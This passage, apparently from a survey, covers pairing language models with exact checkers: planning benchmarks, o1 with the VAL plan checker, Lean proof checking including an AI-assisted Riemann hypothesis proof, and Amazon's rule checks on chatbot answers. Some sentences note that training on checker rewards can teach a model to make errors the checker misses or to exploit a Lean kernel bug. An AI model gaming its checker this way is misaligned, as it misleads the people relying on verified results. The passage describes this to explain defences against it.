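On the other three tasks, self-criticism made the results worse. Success fell from 16% to 2% in graph colouring, from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24, and from 4% to zero in Mystery Blocksworld. The main problem in graph colouring was that GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and then wrote worse ones.

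#### Making the model simulate the plan

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results from a similar loop. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They prompted the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the state that followed. VAL does the same with code. The model could revise its plan up to ten times.

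The last column of the table gives the share of an exact checker's improvement that self-criticism achieved.

| Task | One attempt | Self-criticism | Exact checker | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Deliveries, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
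| Rooms and keys | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Rooms and keys, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Worked examples of criticism and a majority vote over five critiques also helped raise the figure for the smaller Blocksworld problems. In all three pairs, self-criticism came closer to the exact checker on the easier version. This may be because a longer simulation gives the model more chances to lose track of the state.

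The wording of the critic's prompt had a large effect. On a separate set of Blocksworld problems, Gemini solved about 56% in one attempt and 79.5% with the full instructions. Its score fell to 74.4% without the formal definition of the actions, to 64.0% when Bohnet and colleagues also removed the three-step procedure, and to 57.5% when the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning. The earlier failures may therefore have been partly due to how the researchers asked GPT-4 to check. The improvement also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve.

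The self-critic and the exact checker have similar scores in the first row, 89.3% and 91.5%, but they fail in different ways. Bohnet and colleagues found that the self-critic's most frequent error was approving an invalid plan, so a user could receive a wrong plan with the model's approval. The exact checker leaves 8.5% of the problems unsolved, but the user knows which ones.

### What a checker added to o1

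In September 2024, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, whose reasoning is hidden from users. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The model solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model tested. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%.

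It did much worse on longer problems. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. The group then put it in a loop with exact outside checkers for this and four other hard tasks, with these results:

| Task | Alone | With checker | Rounds | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Blocksworld | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 → $139 | $2.00 → $1.29 |
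| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 → $203 | $6.13 → $8.47 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 → $56 | $0.83 → $1.19 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 → $432 | $3.79 → $3.69 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131 → $535 | $16.41 → $17.27 |

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The total cost rose in every row, but the cost per solved problem (last column, calculated from the totals) changed much less. For long Blocksworld problems, it fell by about a third. The group stopped the trip-planning test after four rounds because of the expense.

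The loop gave o1 more attempts as well as a checker, but extra attempts help little without a way to pick out a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues drew 15 answers from GPT-4 and took the most common, its Blocksworld score rose only from 40% to 42%. A checker also helps only if the model can sometimes produce a correct plan. With the same checker, o1-mini's score on the long Blocksworld problems rose from 0.9% to only 10%.

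A cheaper model with an outside critic sometimes matched a reasoning model working alone. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of problems at a cost of $2.70 for the whole test set, while GPT-4o-mini, with an outside critic and up to 50 rounds, solved 97% for $2.48. On travel planning, GPT-4o with critics solved 24%, compared with 10% for o1-preview alone. Combining the reasoning model with critics worked best on this task, with o1-preview solving 65%.

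A plan checker could not help o1 recognise when a problem has no solution. The group gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but failing to find a valid plan doesn't prove that none exists. Proving that takes a complete search, which some classical planners can do. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem.

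### From gut answers to trained deliberation

The bat-and-ball puzzle is a simple example of how models changed between GPT-3 and o1. Nye and colleagues varied the total price and found that GPT-3 subtracted a dollar each time. For totals of $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents. If the total is $T$ dollars, the ball costs $(T-1)/2$, so the right answers were 10, 15 and 35 cents. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT models had largely stopped making such errors. The original puzzle is now a poor test because it is so widely published that a model may have memorised the answer.

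A model that writes out the equation before answering does the calculation that GPT-3 skipped. Bohnet and colleagues prompted a model to check its work in writing like this, whereas o1 does so without special instructions. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train o1 to reason, but it published few details.

A checker can supply such rewards. The model writes many answers to a problem, the checker marks each one, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. If $V(x)$ is 1 when the checker accepts answer $x$ and 0 otherwise, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

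$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\theta}[V(x)] = tp + f(1-p).$$

This is the pass rate $s$ from the analysis of filtering. It can rise because the model is right more often or because it learns to make mistakes that the checker misses. An exact checker rules out the second, at least for the formal problem.

The idea is close to Nye and colleagues' proposal to train a neural module on Z3's outputs. They compared this training to the way people turn slow reasoning into habit. Their module would have learned to check answers, whereas the newer methods mostly train the model that proposes them. Kambhampati and colleagues also recommended training models on plans that had passed outside critics. They argued that a model could not improve by training on plans it had checked itself.

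*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes a direct version, in which a model trains on its own plans that VAL has accepted. The tasks are Blocksworld problems in which the blocks' positions change partway through the plan. A formatting program may add missing brackets but cannot add, remove or reorder actions, so VAL alone determines which plans are valid. The experiment collects plans from 32 problems and tests the model on 80 others that share no underlying structure with them.

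*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a model on planning problems through reinforcement learning with a solver's feedback, then tests it on trip planning, calendars and logic puzzles without further training. If checking learned from formal problems carries over to ordinary ones, developers may need the exact checker only during training. *TripScore* (2025) includes models trained on a less exact reward for travel plans. Part of the score comes from another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which judges a plan's more subjective qualities.

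### Newer models on the same kinds of task

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test than the one o1 took. They created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem. They also ran every problem with all the names replaced by random strings.

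| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner when the names were normal, and almost as many when they were random. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with normal ones.

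These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that takes constant time per token cannot reason in a principled way on its own. But a reasoning model can write more tokens when a problem is harder, and Gemini did so when the names were random. The planners still used far less computing power and did better in some domains. For example, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 planetary rover problems, while Gemini solved 16.

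*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models working alone with a system in which the model translates the problem and a classical planner solves it. On four kinds of planning problem, GPT-5.4 scored 7% to 49% alone and 90% to 100% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% to 99% either way.

GPT-5.4's low scores are hard to explain as an inability to plan, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% alone on the same problems, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it ran with little or no deliberation. If so, the outside planner made up for the missing deliberation and had nothing to add to Gemini 3 Flash.

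La Malfa and colleagues also used three of the scheduling tasks from 2024. Without the planner, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% on calendars, 84% on meetings and 98% on trips, higher than any of the 2024 models had scored in ten rounds with critics. Adding the planner made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 did about as well on calendars and meetings but scored only 5% on trips. These comparisons are approximate because the samples were small and GPT-5-mini graded each plan against a single reference answer. Gundawar and colleagues had found that some calendar problems have several valid answers, so a grader with only one reference may mark valid plans wrong.

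An outside planner can also slow a system down. *SokoBench* (2026) gave reasoning models a planner and a ready-made formal description of Sokoban, so the models only had to translate each puzzle. The models took considerably longer this way than when they reasoned alone.

### Whether the checker still has to be separate

An outside checker is useful even when a model plans well, because a high average score doesn't show which individual plans are wrong. For example, o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems, but its 13 failures might not have looked any different to a user. If the same model checks its own plan, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. An exact checker guarantees that every plan it accepts is valid, however unreliable the model that proposed it, and replaying a plan usually takes little computation. Valmeekam and colleagues consider such a guarantee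 essential where safety is at stake and mistakes cannot be undone. Even Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to discard the language models' invalid plans.

Bohnet and colleagues, however, point out that most planning tasks of interest have no exact checker. Someone first has to write formal rules, and if those rules cover the whole problem, a classical planner may be able to solve it directly. The checker's guarantee also covers only the formal version of the request. If a traveller asks for a quiet hotel and the rules mention only price and dates, the checker will accept a room above a nightclub, while a model that reads the request might flag the problem. Deliberation is also useful for tasks no programmer anticipated.

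Both arguments seem right about different tasks. Suppose an exact checker costs $C$ to build and $c$ to run on each plan, a model writes $m$ plans, and a wrong plan does damage worth $D$ if someone carries it out. Leaving aside the benefit of a second attempt, the checker is worth having when

$$(1-p)D > c + \frac{C}{m}.$$

As models improve, $1-p$ falls, so a checker is worth using only if it takes less work or the stakes are higher. Writing formal rules to plan a single holiday would rarely be worth the trouble. For a warehouse that carries out thousands of similar plans a day, even an error rate of one in a thousand could justify writing them.

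## Machine-checked mathematics and rule checks on chatbot answers

The planning tests counted every problem a system attempted, so they show how often it failed. Reports on systems in use rarely include the failure rate. When a company announces that its AI has proved a theorem, that is good evidence that a proposer and a checker can together solve a problem that hard, but the company usually leaves out the theorems the system tried and failed to prove. One exception is Anthropic's account of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. The company's model, Claude, could not prove the hypothesis but found a smaller result on the way, and without that result the failure might never have become public.

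### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. As Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains, a formal proof leaves no step to the reader's judgement, because a computer checks each one against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers $a$ and $b$ is even:

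1. By the definition of "even", $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$ for some whole numbers $k$ and $m$.
2. By substitution, $a + b = 2k + 2m$.
3. By the distributive law, which Lean's library already contains, $2k + 2m = 2(k + m)$.
4. So $a + b$ is twice a whole number, which is the definition of "even" again.

If a proposer wrote $2k + 2m = 2km$ in step 3, no rule would justify it, and Lean would report an error. In practice, the proposer writes short commands, which Lean expands into a complete proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that proof. As long as the kernel is correct, a mistake in the commands or in the code that expands them cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

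A correct kernel never accepts an invalid proof ($f = 0$), so mathematicians can trust a proof it accepts even if the model that wrote it fails 999 times in 1,000.

Lean has had bugs, however. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards proofs that exploit a flaw in the checker. One defence is to check the finished proof with several kernels written by different people and trust it only if all of them accept it. Requiring unanimity, unlike taking a majority vote, can never let through more wrong proofs than using any one of those kernels alone.

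### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind has published two designs for solving mathematical olympiad problems, and they use the symbolic part differently. In AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, a symbolic engine does most of the reasoning. It deduces everything it can from the facts in a geometry problem. If it doesn't reach the desired conclusion, a language model suggests an addition to the figure, such as a new point, and the engine tries again.

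Suppose a triangle has $AB = AC$, and the task is to prove that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. The model might suggest adding $D$, the midpoint of $BC$. The engine can then deduce that triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. A poor suggestion, such as a random point outside the triangle, wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, so the model's suggestions need little filtering. This design is closer to SOFAI, in which the slow system solves the problem, than to the 2021 loop.

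AlphaProof uses Lean as the checker. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a model based on Google's Gemini first translated about a million problems from English into Lean. The system then trained on formal problems through reinforcement learning. A mistranslation does little harm at this stage, because the result is still a training problem whose proofs Lean can check exactly. For a hard new problem, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on those as well before it found a proof.

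AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Nature* published the paper on it in November 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

According to the lectures, kernel checking completely eliminates "hallucinations". That is true of the steps in a proof, barring bugs, but if someone misstates the competition problem in Lean, the system may produce a valid proof of a different statement.

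### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the Riemann zeta function, $\zeta$, equals zero. Apart from the negative even numbers, all of them should have a real part of one half:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

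The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for human readers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

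- **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published an account of that work 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
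- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted it. Two of these checkers also have formal proofs of their own soundness, which take set theory for granted.

The kernels worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered.

Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) repeated the work on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Rubinstein also listed every axiom behind the result and found only Lean's three standard ones. This check is necessary because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, so a file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

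Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted it. Williams (2026) had already pointed out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the original proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it had unnoticed bugs.

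#### What Lean did during the search

The public record has much more detail about these checks than about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Torres, citing *Quanta Magazine*, describes months of iterative work with an expert guiding Claude. Alpöge chose the general approach, Claude supplied many of the decisive ideas, and together they formalized the argument. It is not clear how often Lean rejected a draft or whether those rejections changed the argument.

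In Anthropic's attempt that August, formalization seems to have come late. Claude already had its smaller result before working with a staff member to translate it into Lean, while two mathematicians examined the work separately. AlphaProof, by contrast, had practised on problems in Lean from the start. For the Riemann hypothesis, the documented benefit of Lean is that people could trust a proof too long for anyone to read. Lean may also have helped a lot in finding the proof, but there is little evidence for that.

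### What is left for people

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3, \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. The real theorem is about positive numbers.

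An expert would notice that error at once, but other statements are far longer. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. Buzzard argues that the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against a statement that is false by accident, like the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against one that is true but says less than it should.

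Sometimes the formal code does not cover a paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily assume that the proof of the main theorem had been checked.

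Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches. Three retractions that share a cause are too few to show how much more reliable the formalized papers are.

People also want to know why a theorem is true, which a kernel's check does not explain. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from several AI systems. Its 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright. For now, a mathematician who wants the complete argument has to read the Lean code.

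### Amazon's check on chatbot answers

A company's refund policy has no formal version in a library, so a checker has to start from the English text. Amazon Web Services sells such a checker, Automated Reasoning checks, to businesses whose chatbots answer questions about written rules. Its developers describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a technical paper by An, Bayless and colleagues. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted a version under the same title in November. The service works in two stages.

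Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model translates the policy into variables and logical rules, $M$. The company's experts can correct the rules, either by reading them or by trying out test questions. Then, for each answer the chatbot gives, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises $P$, such as the customer's age, and a conclusion $C$. A solver compares the three translations, and by default all three must agree in meaning. It then approves the answer only if the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises:

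$$M \land P \models C$$

This test is much stricter than the 2021 test for family stories, which accepted any sentence that contradicted nothing. An answer that is merely consistent with the policy is labeled "Satisfiable" and is not approved, so if the translation omits a fact, the result is usually a refusal.

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits in packs of five. Each credit costs 60 cents and is worth a dollar. Credits can cover up to half of the fee, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax also applies. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough.

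- Without credits, the fee is $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much.
- With 15 credits, the fee rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The credits cover $15 of it and cost $9, so the visitor spends $32.125 in all, or about $35.34 with tax.

The senior can get in with six cents to spare. The solver found a way for the senior to get in and did not approve the chatbot's answer, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged it valid.

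#### What "99% soundness" means

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness. They tested it on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents; 377 of the answers were correct and 186 were not. The service checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions. It gave 179 approvals, 10 of them to incorrect answers. It withheld approval in 962 (85%) of the 1,131 checks on correct answers.

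Soundness here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, or $1 - 10/1{,}689 = 99.4\%$. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards refusing to commit, and say they chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is sensible for a company that runs a chatbot, but a user who is told that an answer passed the check would want to know how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 5.6% of approved answers were wrong.

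The table converts the published counts into the acceptance rates $t$ and $f$ from the analysis of filtering.

| Checker | Right answers approved ($t$) | Wrong answers approved ($f$) | $t/f$ | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 8.3 | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 5.8 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 6.3 | 7.3% |
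| LINC | 6.6% | 0.2% | 37 | 1.3% |

Requiring three matching translations cut wrong approvals by more than half, but also cut correct approvals by nearly half. By $t/f$, Amazon's checker is somewhat better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the answers directly, though Claude approved almost four times as many of the correct answers. LINC, the earlier system that passes translations to a theorem prover, has by far the best $t/f$, but that ratio depends on a single wrong approval, and LINC could not process 696 of the 1,689 cases.

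The share of approved answers that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot is right. Two-thirds of the answers in the test were right. If $t$ and $f$ stayed the same, about 0.6% of approved answers would be wrong for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and about 11% for one that is right half the time.

Amazon made these measurements of its own product, on a test set that it has not released. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and they say that real chatbot errors may look different. The ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers, because the researchers ran each answer through the checker three times. Amazon names users in education, finance and logistics, which shows that businesses find the service worth using, but not how many wrong answers have reached their customers.

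#### Revising the refused answers

When the service doesn't approve an answer, it can return the rules involved or a scenario in which the answer would be false, and the chatbot can use these to revise the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. As in the 2021 work on family stories, the same checker was used to guide the revisions and to judge whether they succeeded.

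On the test documents, An and colleagues had other judges review the revised answers. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's checker approved 23.6% of them. A panel of three language-model calls disputed approvals amounting to 10.1% of all the answers, or about 43% of those approved. A second judge disputed about 26% of the approvals. Both judges make mistakes, so the true error rate could be well below either figure. It could still plausibly be higher than in the first test, because every extra round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

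#### Where the errors get in

Lean and Amazon's solver both apply logic exactly, but they differ in how much of the task was formal before checking began. For the Riemann hypothesis, the proof was already in Lean, and only one famous statement had to be translated from English. Experts had done that once, in public, and many people had reason to look for mistakes. Amazon's service uses language models to translate the whole policy and every new question and answer, usually with nobody reading the result. Comparing three translations catches errors that differ between them, but not a misreading that all three share.

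Some policies have no single correct translation into logic. Ryanair's refund policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but An and colleagues could not tell from the wording whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Elsewhere, the policy says that people who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and only later lists exceptions. The automatic translation turned this general rule into one without exceptions, so the checker treated the case of a passenger who had been denied boarding as impossible.

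An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for this policy, then compared the two versions on 62 test answers. The corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. About a third of the tests were not used to make the corrections. Because the test included only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The checker with corrected rules still refused 24 of the 44 correct answers.
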